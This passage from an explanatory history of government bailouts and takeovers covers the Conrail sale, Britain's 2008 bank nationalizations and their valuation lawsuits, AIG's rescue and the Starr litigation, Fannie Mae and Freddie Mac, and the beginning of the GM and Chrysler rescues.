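The 1981 act allowed the sale to go ahead unless both houses of Congress objected. But the Supreme Court had struck down such vetoes in 1983, so Congress had to pass a law to approve the sale. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that many members feared higher freight rates and thousands of layoffs. By August 1986 Norfolk Southern's offer no longer stood, and in October Congress authorized a public share sale instead.

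On March 26, 1987, the government sold its 85 percent stake in Conrail for $1.65 billion. Cash from Conrail raised the total to $1.875 billion, according to Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter. Dayton had estimated that the government's shares could be worth from $1.2 billion to $4.9 billion, with a middle estimate of $2.8 billion, so the price was toward the low end. Conrail remained independent until the late 1990s, when CSX and Norfolk Southern divided it, according to the Cato Institute.

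Dayton counts $7.4 billion of federal spending on Conrail and its predecessors, so the sale returned about 25 cents per dollar. In 1985 prices the spending was $10.3 billion, which reduces the return to about 18 cents. These figures overstate the net cost somewhat, because part of the Penn Central settlement went back to the Treasury to pay the old railroad's debts. They also exclude the value of the freight and commuter service that the money preserved.

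The $2.8 billion paid to the bankrupt railroads was compensation for their property, which the government would have owed under almost any compulsory takeover. Excluding that payment, the government recovered about 40 percent of what it spent. When Congress ordered the transfer, it allowed only $500 million in government-backed bonds for the compensation and expected Conrail's securities to cover the rest.

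## Britain's nationalized banks, 2007–2025

In 2008 the British government took control of three failing banks, each in a different way. It nationalized Northern Rock under a new law, broke up Bradford & Bingley over a weekend, and bought most of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) with the bank's agreement. Unlike Penn Central's creditors, who had eventually received cash for a railroad that lost money, Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing, although on paper the bank's assets were worth more than its debts.

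### The run on Northern Rock

Northern Rock was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Most British banks relied mainly on deposits to fund their loans, but Northern Rock borrowed heavily from other financial institutions and sold bonds backed by its mortgages. Both sources dried up in August 2007, and the bank could no longer pay its debts as they fell due, according to the High Court's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009).

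In early September 2007 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks, agreed in principle to support Northern Rock. The Bank of England prefers to keep emergency loans secret at first, but the BBC reported the plan on September 13. Over the next few days depositors withdrew about £4.45 billion, nearly a fifth of the savings held at Northern Rock. The government promised to guarantee their deposits. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion. The loans carried a premium interest rate, and the Bank of England could demand repayment at any time.

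The government wanted a private buyer for Northern Rock, but by February 2008 it had only two proposals, one from a group led by Virgin and one from the bank's managers. Both relied on continued public support at less than the market price. Under Virgin's plan, taxpayers would have received a share of the returns only if the business became worth at least £2.7 billion to its investors. On February 17 Chancellor Alistair Darling rejected both proposals because private investors would have kept most of the gains while taxpayers carried much of the risk.

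Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act four days later. It let the Treasury take over a British deposit-taking bank to prevent a serious threat to the financial system or, if it had already supported the bank for that reason, to protect the public interest. Northern Rock's shares passed to the state on February 22, and Darling appointed Ron Sandler to run the bank on a commercial basis. Unlike Truman in 1952, Darling had clear authority from the legislature. The shareholders challenged only the price, not the nationalization itself.

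### The no-support valuation rule

Section 5 of the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 required an independent valuer to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial assistance and would provide no more, apart from the Bank of England's ordinary money-market facilities. A separate order required the valuer also to assume that Northern Rock could not stay in business and was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. Both sides agreed that this second assumption added nothing to the first, because the bank would have failed without support.

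A valuer, Andrew Caldwell, calculated the price, which the act did not set at zero. He began with a balance sheet that showed assets of £106.3 billion and liabilities of £104.7 billion, and the difference of about £1.6 billion belonged to the shareholders. He then assumed that Northern Rock had repaid the Bank of England in full just before the takeover and worked out what it would have had to sell. The Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011) sets out his figures.

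| Step | £ million |
|---|---|
| Shareholders' funds before repayment | 1,629 |
| Debt to the Bank of England, with deferred interest | 25,377 |
| Cash and government bonds used to repay it | 2,323 |
| Amount left to raise by selling mortgages | 23,054 |
| Book value of the mortgages sold, at 85 percent of that value | 27,122 |
| Loss on the mortgages | 4,068 |
| Shareholders' funds after repayment | −2,439 |

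The mortgages would sell at a discount because few buyers had money and all would know the bank had to sell at once. Caldwell used a discount of 15 percent, but about 6.6 percent would have been enough to wipe out the shareholders. The bank would have had to sell a quarter of its assets, and the shareholders' stake was only 1.5 percent of the total.

Harbinger Capital Partners, an investment firm with an interest in £277 million of preference shares, argued that Caldwell had misread the act and should have assumed only that the Bank of England had demanded repayment, not that it had been repaid. An administrator could then have sold the assets over five years or more, which Harbinger said would have repaid every creditor and the preference shareholders in full. Even on this reading, the ordinary shareholders would have received only a little.

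The tribunal rejected the argument because it thought a slow repayment would amount to continued state support, which the act required the valuer to ignore. Harbinger's own expert had accepted the 15 percent discount. The Court of Appeal agreed with the tribunal in 2013, but one of the three judges dissented, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013).

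### SRM and Grainger

Other shareholders sued, arguing that the rule itself violated their property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. They included SRM and RAB, two investment funds based in the Cayman Islands that together owned almost 20 percent of Northern Rock. The funds had bought their shares after the Bank of England's support became public. They sued alongside representatives of about 150,000 small shareholders, including Dennis Grainger, a former employee of the bank.

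The High Court ruled against Northern Rock's former shareholders in February 2009. It distinguished a law that pays owners nothing from one that values their property on fair assumptions, even if that value turns out to be zero. The judges considered the assumptions fair because Northern Rock had no right to the state's loans and could not have found the money elsewhere. The state could have refused to lend in September 2007 and then bought the bank at its value in insolvency. The judges saw no reason why it should pay more in February 2008 because it had kept the bank open.

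The shareholders also blamed the regulators. The FSA's chief executive had admitted that its supervision of Northern Rock was not rigorous enough. The judges answered that the bank's managers, whom shareholders could have removed, were mainly responsible, and that regulators owed their duties to depositors and the financial system. The funds' claim that they had expected support to continue was especially weak, because both bought more shares in February 2008, after the Treasury had announced the valuation rule on January 21.

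The Court of Appeal upheld this decision in July 2009 and allowed the government more freedom than the High Court did. The High Court had treated the nationalization as a fairly narrow financial choice, but the Court of Appeal saw it as part of a policy to protect the whole economy. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

The shareholders then took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which unanimously rejected it as "manifestly ill-founded" in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), without proceeding to a full judgment. The judges agreed that the government deserved wide discretion during a financial crisis. They added that letting shareholders profit from public support would encourage other banks to take risks and rely on a rescue, a problem known as moral hazard. A US judge later reasoned similarly about AIG, whose shares would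 have been worthless without help.

The court did not treat Northern Rock as one of the exceptional cases in which a state may pay nothing, because the rule allowed Caldwell to consider the bank's assets and did not make a zero valuation inevitable. That reasoning is formally correct, but Caldwell had to assume immediate repayment, so he could have reached a positive figure only if the mortgages had sold for very close to their full value, which was unlikely in February 2008.

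### Splitting Bradford & Bingley

Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, lost the confidence of investors in September 2008. On Saturday, September 27, the FSA decided that the bank no longer met the conditions for taking deposits. The Treasury auctioned the bank's savings business that weekend, and Abbey, a British bank owned by Spain's Santander, won. The savings business was split from the rest of the bank at 8:00 on Monday morning, and the branches opened as usual.

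Abbey took Bradford & Bingley's branches and about £20 billion of its deposits, while the state took £41 billion of mortgage assets, according to Abbey National's *Bradford & Bingley's direct channels and retail deposits to transfer to Abbey* (2008). The state also took over Bradford & Bingley's shares.

Deposits are debts a bank owes its customers, so Abbey needed money to match them. The Bank of England's *Bradford & Bingley plc Statement by the Chancellor* (2008) put the initial payments at about £14 billion from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which protects savers when a bank fails, and about £4 billion from the Treasury. Under the *Bradford & Bingley plc Transfer of Securities and Property etc. Order 2008*, the Treasury held back £612 million of what it would otherwise have owed Abbey, which was in effect the price Abbey paid for the business. The scheme and the Treasury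 received claims on whatever the old mortgages brought in.

The same order barred lenders, bondholders and suppliers from ending their contracts or demanding early payment because of the transfer. Otherwise, the takeover could have set off claims that drained the company of cash. The state kept the chief executive, Richard Pym, to manage the change. The no-support rule applied to these shareholders too.

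### Getting the money back

The state also split Northern Rock in two. It sold the bank's ongoing business to Virgin Money in January 2012 and kept most of the old mortgages, which it managed together with Bradford & Bingley's through a state company, UK Asset Resolution. By April 2019 the part the state kept had repaid the £21.7 billion it owed the government in 2010.

Bradford & Bingley had repaid its compensation scheme loan by 2018 and the £11.32 billion it owed the government by May 2019, as UK Asset Resolution reports in *Bradford & Bingley*. In 2021 the government sold what remained of both companies for £5.2 billion, according to Glen (2021), the minister responsible.

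### Buying shares in RBS

RBS was one of the largest banks in the world, with more than 40 million customers. In October 2008 the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in RBS and other banks. By late 2009 the Treasury had bought £37 billion of shares in RBS and Lloyds and agreed to buy more, according to the National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009).

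The government put £45.5 billion into RBS over 2008 and 2009 by buying new shares from the bank. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but those shares now represented a much smaller part of the company. The government's holding peaked at 84.4 percent. No one had to sell, so there was no compulsory taking to compensate.

RBS had agreed to the deal, though it had few alternatives. Some of the support for RBS and HBOS, which became part of Lloyds, had been secret. Northern Rock's shareholders complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the two banks had received more than £60 billion of help on terms that left their shareholders with some value.

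The Treasury set up a company it owned, UK Financial Investments, to manage the government's shares in RBS at arm's length from ministers and prepare to sell them. RBS's own board ran the bank. UK Government Investments later took over the company's work.

The first sale of RBS shares, in August 2015, raised £2.1 billion, less than the government had paid for them. The National Audit Office still considered it value for money, partly because the Treasury did not want to be a permanent investor, according to Public Finance's *RBS share sale 'value for money' despite loss, says NAO* (2017). The government then sold shares to investors and back to the bank, which had renamed itself NatWest. More than half the sale proceeds came from a plan to sell shares gradually on the market from 2021. The government sold its last shares on May 30, 2025.

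The UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest* reports that share sales raised £24.8 billion and dividends another £4.9 billion. Fees and a payment to end the Treasury's special dividend rights added about £5.3 billion. The Treasury recovered about £35 billion in total, or 77 pence for each pound invested, leaving a loss of about £10.5 billion before the cost of borrowing the money for almost 17 years. The government said that letting RBS collapse would almost certainly have cost far more. That is a good argument for rescuing the bank, but it does not show that the Treasury paid the right price for the shares. Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership* reports that the Treasury paid an average of 502 pence per share. It also reports a £900 million profit on Lloyds.

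The government therefore lost money on RBS, whose owners kept part of their investment, and recovered its loans to Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, whose owners it had removed. Much of the difference arose because the government held shares in RBS but lent to the other two banks. Lenders to those two ranked ahead of shareholders, and the Bank of England's loans to Northern Rock were backed by assets worth more than twice their value. RBS's losses reduced the value of the Treasury's shares.

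### Solvent but short of cash

The Northern Rock shareholders' best argument was that their bank had been healthy apart from a shortage of cash. The FSA called it solvent and praised its lending in September 2007, and Darling repeated this on the day he announced the nationalization. He also expected Northern Rock to repay the loans it had received in full, with interest. The shareholders said that someone who saves another person's property deserves a reward but may not keep the property. In their view, the interest and fees were the reward.

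The government replied that Northern Rock was solvent only in the sense that its assets exceeded its liabilities on paper. It could not pay its bills, which is enough to close a company under ordinary insolvency law. Taxpayers had taken on £56 billion of loans and guarantees for a bank that the stock market valued at £379 million. They would have borne heavy losses if house prices had fallen far enough, so the government thought they should also receive any gains.

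The later repayments do not prove that the shares had value in February 2008, because the state could raise money when Northern Rock could not, and so could wait eleven years for borrowers to pay off their mortgages. The share price of 90 pence is not strong evidence either, since buyers were betting on a private deal with public support. At that price, the government would have been paying shareholders for the effect of its own help.

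The assumption that Northern Rock had to repay everything at once is harder to defend. The Bank of England had the right to demand this but did not intend to, because a forced sale would have damaged the financial system it was trying to protect. A fairer rule might have been to charge Northern Rock the full price of the risk taxpayers were taking and leave any remaining value to the shareholders. But nobody else was offering such loans, so there was no market price to use, and a lender with that much bargaining power could have demanded most of the company anyway.

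The treatment of RBS weakens the argument about moral hazard. A manager who compared RBS with Northern Rock might conclude that shareholders fare better if their bank fails later and on a larger scale. The High Court refused to consider how the government had treated other banks in different circumstances. This makes sense when deciding whether Northern Rock's price was fair, but a policy meant to discourage risky banking needs to treat similar banks alike. RBS's shareholders were treated less harshly than Northern Rock's, but they still lost most of their share of the company.

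### The Banking Act 2009

Britain had no permanent law for dealing with failing banks before 2008. The takeover powers in the 2008 act lapsed on February 20, 2009, a year after Parliament passed it, according to explanatory notes published by Better Regulation. The government had begun consulting on a permanent system in October 2007 and introduced a bill eight days after the Bradford & Bingley split.

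The Banking Act 2009 created the special resolution regime, which gave the authorities three main ways to deal with a failing bank. The Bank of England could sell all or part of the bank to a private buyer, as the Treasury had done with Bradford & Bingley's deposits. It could also move the business to a temporary "bridge bank", which it would own until it found a buyer. Or the Treasury could take the bank into temporary public ownership, as it had with Northern Rock.

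The new act also kept the principle behind the no-support rule by requiring valuers to disregard special help from the Bank of England or the Treasury. Since then, investors buying shares in a British bank have known that they cannot expect payment for value that depends on a public rescue. Northern Rock's long-standing shareholders had no such warning when they invested, because the government announced the rule only a month before it took their shares.

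## The rescue of AIG and its shareholders' lawsuit, 2008–2018

Less than two weeks before Britain split up Bradford & Bingley, the US government took control of American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), part of the country's central bank, lent AIG up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of the company in return. About 275,000 shareholders later joined a lawsuit over the deal. They persuaded one judge that the demand was illegal but received no money.

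### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG's insurance companies were profitable in September 2008, but two of its other businesses, which had bet heavily on American mortgages, were draining its cash.

One AIG subsidiary sold credit default swaps, a kind of insurance on debt. AIG collected premiums from banks and promised to pay if certain bonds defaulted. Many of these were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle together other debts, here largely risky home loans. Unlike an ordinary insurer, which pays only after a loss, AIG also had to hand over cash as security if the market value of a CDO fell, or if a rating agency downgraded the CDO or AIG itself. It could therefore owe billions on bonds that had not defaulted.

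According to the trial judge's opinion in the shareholders' case, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015), AIG stopped insuring new CDOs of this type in 2005. But its existing contracts let CDO managers replace earlier mortgages with worse ones from 2006 and 2007, and AIG had not protected itself against that risk.

The other business lent out securities in exchange for cash. The borrowers could return the securities and demand their cash within days, but AIG had invested that money in mortgage bonds that matured in about five years. By September 2008, 84 percent of the cash was in subprime mortgages or the next grade up. Northern Rock had made a similar mistake by funding long mortgages with short-term loans.

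AIG raised $20 billion from investors in May 2008, the largest private fundraising in history at the time. In July its chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, whether AIG could borrow there if necessary. Geithner thought it unlikely, because AIG was not a bank and he worried about moral hazard.

On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. The estimate rose to $45 billion on Sunday and at least $75 billion on Monday, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Bankers from JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs worked through the night on a private loan but gave up, mainly because AIG seemed to need tens of billions more than it was worth.

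### The loan of September 16

Most of the world's big banks had contracts with AIG, and officials feared that its failure would cause a global panic. On Tuesday, September 16, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved a loan. Geithner gave Willumstad about two hours to get AIG's directors to agree and told him he would lose his job. The Treasury had already found his replacement, Edward Liddy, a retired head of the insurer Allstate, in a three-hour search.

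The directors approved the loan, with one voting against it. They expected shareholders to get nothing in a bankruptcy, whereas the loan would leave shareholders with a fifth of the company.

AIG could borrow up to $85 billion for two years at 8.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, or about 12 percent at first. It also owed an initial fee of 2 percent, or $1.7 billion, and another 2.5 percent every three months. The New York Fed required collateral, which it counted at 25 percent below market value. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which was also short of cash, borrowed more from the Federal Reserve that month on much easier terms.

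| | AIG | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, September 29, 2008 | $55 billion | $97.3 billion |
| Interest rate | 12% | 2.25–3% |
| Initial fee | 2% | None |
| Charge on unused credit | 8.5% | None |
| Discount on collateral | 25% | 6–10% |
| Share of the company | 79.9% | None |

*Source: Wheeler.*

Wheeler thought this difference had no legitimate purpose. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because Morgan Stanley borrowed through a program of overnight loans for securities dealers, which AIG was not eligible to join. An expert for the government also testified that lending to AIG was extremely risky. But some officials thought at the time that the terms were too harsh. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, compared the interest rate to a loan shark's, and in November the government cut it by 5.5 percentage points, partly because the cost was weakening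 AIG.

### Why 79.9 percent, and how the government avoided a vote

The government kept its stake just under 80 percent because at 80 percent or more, the New York Fed would probably have had to add AIG's assets and debts to its own books. The Federal Reserve's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, testified that this would have doubled its balance sheet.

The Board of Governors had approved warrants for the stake. Exercising them would have cost about $30 billion, or $2.50 each for 12 billion new shares. AIG had already issued 3 billion of the 5 billion common shares its charter allowed, so shareholders would have had to vote to authorize more.

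On September 21 the New York Fed asked for convertible preferred stock instead. AIG's directors could issue this stock without a shareholder vote, and it would give the government 79.9 percent of the votes as soon as it was issued. A lawyer for the New York Fed had written four days earlier that avoiding a shareholder vote was "a primary goal". The stated price was $500,000 plus the promise of the loan. AIG's directors accepted the change, but the Board of Governors never voted on it.

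The New York Fed and the Treasury both doubted they could legally own the stock. Baxter solved this by putting it in a trust for the Treasury's benefit, run by three trustees whom the New York Fed chose. Alvarez had warned that owning the stock would not work for the Federal Reserve, "trust or no trust". The trust did not exist until January 2009, but hundreds of officials and advisers had been overseeing AIG since September 2008, at AIG's expense.

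To sell its stake on the stock market, the government needed to convert the preferred stock into common shares. After some shareholders sued in Delaware, AIG conceded that any increase in the number of common shares it could issue would need a separate vote by the common shareholders. A proposed increase failed at a shareholder meeting in June 2009. At the same meeting, shareholders agreed to combine every 20 existing shares into one, because the New York Stock Exchange was threatening to remove companies whose shares traded below $1. This left about 150 million issued shares but did not lower the 5 billion limit on how many AIG could issue, so the government could later convert its stock without a separate vote by the common shareholders.

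The shareholders who sued called this a trick. Wheeler found little evidence for that, and the lead plaintiff had voted for the change itself.

### Further support and a $22.7 billion profit

The first loan was not enough, so in October 2008 the Federal Reserve offered AIG another $37.8 billion for its securities lending business. In November the Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's preferred stock, using a rescue fund that Congress had created in October, and the following spring it agreed to provide up to $30 billion more. Wheeler found that AIG received nearly $100 billion beyond the original loan, which would bring the total to almost $185 billion. AIG never had all of it at once, because it used the Treasury's $40 billion to repay part of what it owed the New York Fed.

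The New York Fed also set up two companies to take over the assets that were draining AIG's cash. One paid $19.8 billion for mortgage bonds from the securities lending business. The other bought CDOs with a face value of $62.1 billion from banks that had insured them with AIG through credit default swaps, and the swaps were cancelled. The New York Fed had tried to negotiate a discount, but the banks ended up with the full face value and took no loss on these contracts. AIG's shareholders gave up most of their company in the rescue.

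AIG sold insurance businesses worth billions of dollars and finished repaying the New York Fed in January 2011, with $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government then converted its preferred stock into 92.1 percent of AIG's common shares. It sold these shares for $51.6 billion between May 2011 and December 2012. It made a profit of $22.7 billion on the whole rescue, whereas Britain lost money on RBS.

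### The shareholders' two claims

In November 2011 Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims, seeking more than $40 billion for itself and other shareholders. Starr's chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Witnesses at the 37-day trial included Geithner, former Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

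Starr argued that the 79.9 percent stake was an illegal exaction or, if officials had the power to demand it, a taking that required just compensation.

An earlier case shows how an illegal exaction works. A shipping company needed the government's permission to sell two ships to a foreign buyer, and officials agreed on condition that it pay $20,000. The company paid, then sued. In 1960 the Court of Claims held that the power to refuse a sale did not include the power to charge for approving it.

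### What section 13(3) allowed

The New York Fed had made the loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress passed in 1932. The section let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five governors approved, the borrower provided good security and other banks would not lend enough. From 1932 to 1936 the Federal Reserve made 123 such loans, including one of $300,000 to the typewriter maker Smith-Corona and one of $250,000 to a vegetable grower. The loan to AIG was the largest ever and the only one for which the government received shares.

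Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that section 13(3) did not allow the government to demand AIG shares in return for a loan. The law let the Federal Reserve set an interest rate but mentioned no other payment for a loan. The government relied on a clause that made loans subject to "limitations, restrictions, and regulations", and on the reserve banks' general power to do whatever their business required. Wheeler answered that officials can use such a general power to carry out a task Congress has given them, but not to take on a different one.

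He also rejected a comparison with collateral, because a lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, but the government had kept the shares. He thought the trust made no difference, since the New York Fed chose the trustees and they worked for the Treasury's benefit.

The government's best practical argument was that AIG's directors had agreed to the terms. Wheeler doubted that they had a real choice, but he did not think it mattered, because a citizen's agreement to an unlawful demand does not make it lawful. He quoted Justice Jackson, who had refused in the steel case to let an emergency take the place of a statute. Some of the government's own advisers had foreseen the problem. A lawyer at its outside law firm wrote on September 17, 2008, that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

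In October 2008, a few weeks after the AIG loan, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose any warrants or other potential equity it received for section 13(3) loans. A court could infer from this that Congress knew about the AIG deal and accepted it, much as the Supreme Court inferred Congress's acceptance from related laws in *Dames & Moore*. But this law came after the deal, and requiring officials to report something is a weak form of permission.

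Brookings' *Starr v. United States Ruling Favors Legality over Expediency but Not Enough* called Wheeler's decision the first decisive court rebuke of the government's response to the crisis.

### Why the judge awarded nothing

Starr claimed $35.4 billion. Its expert multiplied the September 24, 2008 share price of $3.31 by 14.7 billion shares, including those the government could obtain, to value the whole company at $48.6 billion. The government's 79.9 percent came to $38.9 billion, and the expert deducted 8.9 percent of that for certain other securities.

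But AIG's shares were worth $3.31 only because investors knew about the loan. Wheeler thought it would be unfair to make the government pay for value it had created. Like the Supreme Court in the Kimball Laundry case, he asked what the owners had lost, not what the government had gained. To measure the loss, he considered what their shares would have been worth if the government had done nothing. AIG would have filed for bankruptcy within days, almost certainly leaving the shareholders with nothing, so he awarded them no damages.

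Wheeler's rule is close to the British rule that valued Northern Rock as if it had no state support. But Parliament had written the British rule into the law that authorized the takeover, while Wheeler applied his to a takeover he had just found illegal.

He was uncomfortable with the result. By this reasoning, he wrote, the government could impose almost any terms on a company it saved from bankruptcy and never have to pay damages.

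### Should the government have kept its profit?

According to a comment on Election Law Blog, the zero award seemed to make perfect sense as a matter of remedies. Damages normally put people in the position they would have been in without the wrong, and most of the value of AIG's shares came from a risk taxpayers had taken. If the rescue had failed, the shareholders would not have shared the public's losses.

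The size of the shareholders' loss depends on what officials would have done if they had not demanded shares. Wheeler held that the loan was lawful but the demand for shares was not. He also found that officials were not prepared to let AIG go bankrupt, because they believed the consequences would be catastrophic. If they had obeyed the law as he read it, they might well have lent the money at 12 percent and taken no shares, which would have left AIG's shareholders much better off.

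The government could reply that it would have asked for something else. One of its experts testified that interest and fees alone would not have covered the risk of lending to AIG. Officials might have charged a higher rate or asked Congress for permission to take shares. The loss could then be anywhere from nothing to many billions of dollars, and a court would have to guess the outcome of negotiations that never took place.

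The shipping case is also hard to reconcile with a zero award. Officials could lawfully have refused to let the company sell its ships at all, but the court did not accept that as a reason for charging $20,000. The usual remedy in exaction cases is to return what the government had no right to demand, so it seems odd to let the government keep it under a rule from takings law, which covers lawful acts.

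Returning the shares' value would have been more complicated than returning a fee. Wheeler wrote that common sense suggested giving the shareholders the $22.7 billion that the government had made by selling their stock, but that figure was the profit on the entire rescue. His own findings put the proceeds from the disputed stake at $17.6 billion, which depended partly on the later support. Starr based its claim on the market price in September 2008, not on the government's profit.

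Zero was probably a fair estimate of what the shareholders would have had without a rescue. Using that comparison as a rule for future rescues is much harder to justify, because officials who break the law can keep the gain. The shareholders also could not easily have stopped the deal in advance. Unlike the steel companies, which won an injunction in 1952, AIG had consented, and its shareholders did not learn the full terms until the deal was done.

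### The appeal

Both sides appealed. In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out Wheeler's ruling on the stake without deciding whether he was right. The majority opinion, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017), held that any claim over the stake belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders.

This was because AIG had issued new stock, and the government had not taken anyone's existing shares. The new stock made every old share a smaller part of the company. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, a court asks who suffered the harm and who would receive any money recovered. If a company issues new shares too cheaply, the company is the victim and would receive the money, so its directors decide whether to sue. AIG's directors had refused Starr's request to sue, and Starr did not appeal the dismissal of the claims it had tried to bring on AIG's behalf.

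Delaware law makes an exception when a controlling shareholder uses its control to issue itself shares at the minority's expense. Starr argued that the government had controlled AIG since September 16. Prost replied that a lender can have enormous bargaining power over a company without controlling it, and has no duty to protect the company's shareholders. Prost's reply is open to question, because the government's choice of chief executive had been running AIG for four days when the company signed the final agreement. But most of the directors who approved the agreement had been on the board before the rescue and did not depend on the government.

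A third judge, Evan Wallach, agreed that Starr should lose but would have dismissed the exaction claim for lack of jurisdiction, partly because he did not think section 13(3) prohibited the government from taking shares. The two judges who addressed the legal question therefore disagreed, and the other two left it open.

In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), the Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case. The Court denied review on March 26, 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

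The appeal ruling gives a government a reason to ask a company for new shares instead of taking existing ones from shareholders. The directors who agree to such a deal also decide whether to challenge it, and the government may have helped choose them. At AIG, the trustees proposed new directors in June 2009.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Ten days before the AIG loan, the government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship. Congress had created them in 1938 and 1970, but by 2008 they had private shareholders.

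The government had much clearer authority to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A law passed in July 2008 let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, act as conservator and let the Treasury buy the companies' securities. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. In return, it received preferred stock that paid a 10 percent dividend and warrants for 79.9 percent of each company's common shares.

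In 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a "profit sweep". Each quarter the companies had to pay the Treasury all their net worth above a small reserve. The other shareholders kept their shares but could no longer benefit from any profits. They sued, arguing that a conservator is supposed to preserve a company's assets.

In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not exceeded its powers. The 2008 law let it consider its own interests, and therefore the public's, even when another decision would have been better for the companies. The justices also held that the president must be free to dismiss the agency's director, but did not treat this as a reason to cancel the profit sweep.

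### Section 13(3) after Dodd-Frank

Congress rewrote section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Federal Reserve can now make emergency loans only through a program open to a broad group of borrowers. It cannot lend to insolvent borrowers, start a program without the Treasury secretary's approval, or design one to help a particular company avoid bankruptcy. As Prost notes, it must also tell Congress what interest, fees and other "items of value" it receives for its loans. The loan to AIG would not be allowed under these rules, whatever the government asked for in return, because it was made to a single company and not through a broad program.

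Dodd-Frank also gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation a way to take over and wind down a large financial company whose failure would threaten the economy. Shareholders are paid last, and the company does not survive.

The new limits apply to the Federal Reserve. Congress could still authorize a rescue of a single company, as it did for Chrysler in 1980, and could state in the law whether the government may take shares.

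## General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–2014

In December 2008 Chrysler, which Congress had rescued in 1980, asked for help again, as did General Motors (GM). Congress did not pass a rescue bill, but the government rescued both carmakers with money meant for the financial system. It took each through a bankruptcy sale in about six weeks and became GM's majority owner.

### Bank rescue money for carmakers

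Americans bought 13.2 million cars and light trucks in 2008, down from 17.3 million in 2000. About 90 percent of buyers needed a loan, and the financial crisis had made loans scarce. By early December neither General Motors nor Chrysler could borrow enough to keep operating, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009). On December 10 the House passed a bill to lend them $14 billion from an existing Energy Department program. The next day senators voted 52–35 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome its opponents.

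On December 19, 2008, President George W. Bush announced that the carmakers would get loans from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion fund that Congress had created in October. His administration had previously said that the carmakers did not qualify. The law let the Treasury buy troubled assets from "any financial institution", a term that included, but was not limited to, banks, credit unions, securities dealers and insurers.

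The government later argued in court that an industry counts as a financial institution if it is so closely tied to the banks that its troubles could harm them. This reading fits the law's purpose of restoring financial stability, and both carmakers had lending arms. But every example in the law is a business that mainly handles money, and the reading could cover almost any large company that owes enough to banks.

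Congress's intent is harder to determine. The House would have had little need for a separate bill if its members thought TARP already covered carmakers. But most of the senators who voted on the bill supported it. In January 2009 Congress also declined to block the second half of the fund, from which GM drew another $4 billion, though that decision also affected help for banks. The wording of the law favors the critics, but the Panel noted that nobody had mounted an effective challenge.

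### Control through loan conditions

The first loans came to $13.4 billion for GM and $4 billion for Chrysler. In return, the companies had to sell their private jets, get approval for some executives' bonuses and report on their spending. Each also had to submit a plan by February 17 showing that it could survive and repay the government in full.

Steven Rattner, a private equity investor, and Ron Bloom, a former adviser to the steelworkers' union, led the team that reviewed these plans for President Obama. On March 30 Obama announced that neither plan was good enough. GM had assumed it would lose 0.3 percentage points of market share a year, although it had been losing 0.7 points a year for three decades. The team thought Chrysler could not survive alone and would lend it more only if it formed an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat. The team offered GM enough money to operate for 60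 days and Chrysler enough for 30.

Rattner had also asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and Wagoner did. The Treasury owned no GM shares at the time and had no legal right to dismiss him. But GM would soon run out of cash without another loan, so its board could not easily refuse. Short-term loans repeatedly gave officials this kind of influence, because they could set new terms at each deadline.

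Banks had received TARP money on easier conditions. The Panel observed that the Treasury had not reviewed the banks' business plans or demanded that top managers leave and shareholders give up their stakes.

### The government-financed bankruptcy sale

An ordinary reorganization under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code is slow, because creditors receive detailed information and vote on a plan. Section 363 of the code offers a faster route, in which the bankrupt company sells its assets with a judge's approval. Large companies had often used it before 2009. The Second Circuit's *In Re Chrysler LLC* (2009), an appeals court ruling, describes how the sale of Chrysler worked:

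1. Chrysler, Fiat and the Treasury negotiated the terms on which a new company would buy Chrysler's operating assets.
2. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, 2009. The US and Canadian governments agreed to lend it $4.96 billion to get through the next 60 days.
3. The bankruptcy court gave other buyers a chance to bid, but none did.
4. The judge approved the sale on June 1. The new company, with $6 billion in government loans, paid $2 billion in cash for the factories, brands and selected contracts, and took over only the debts it had agreed to accept.
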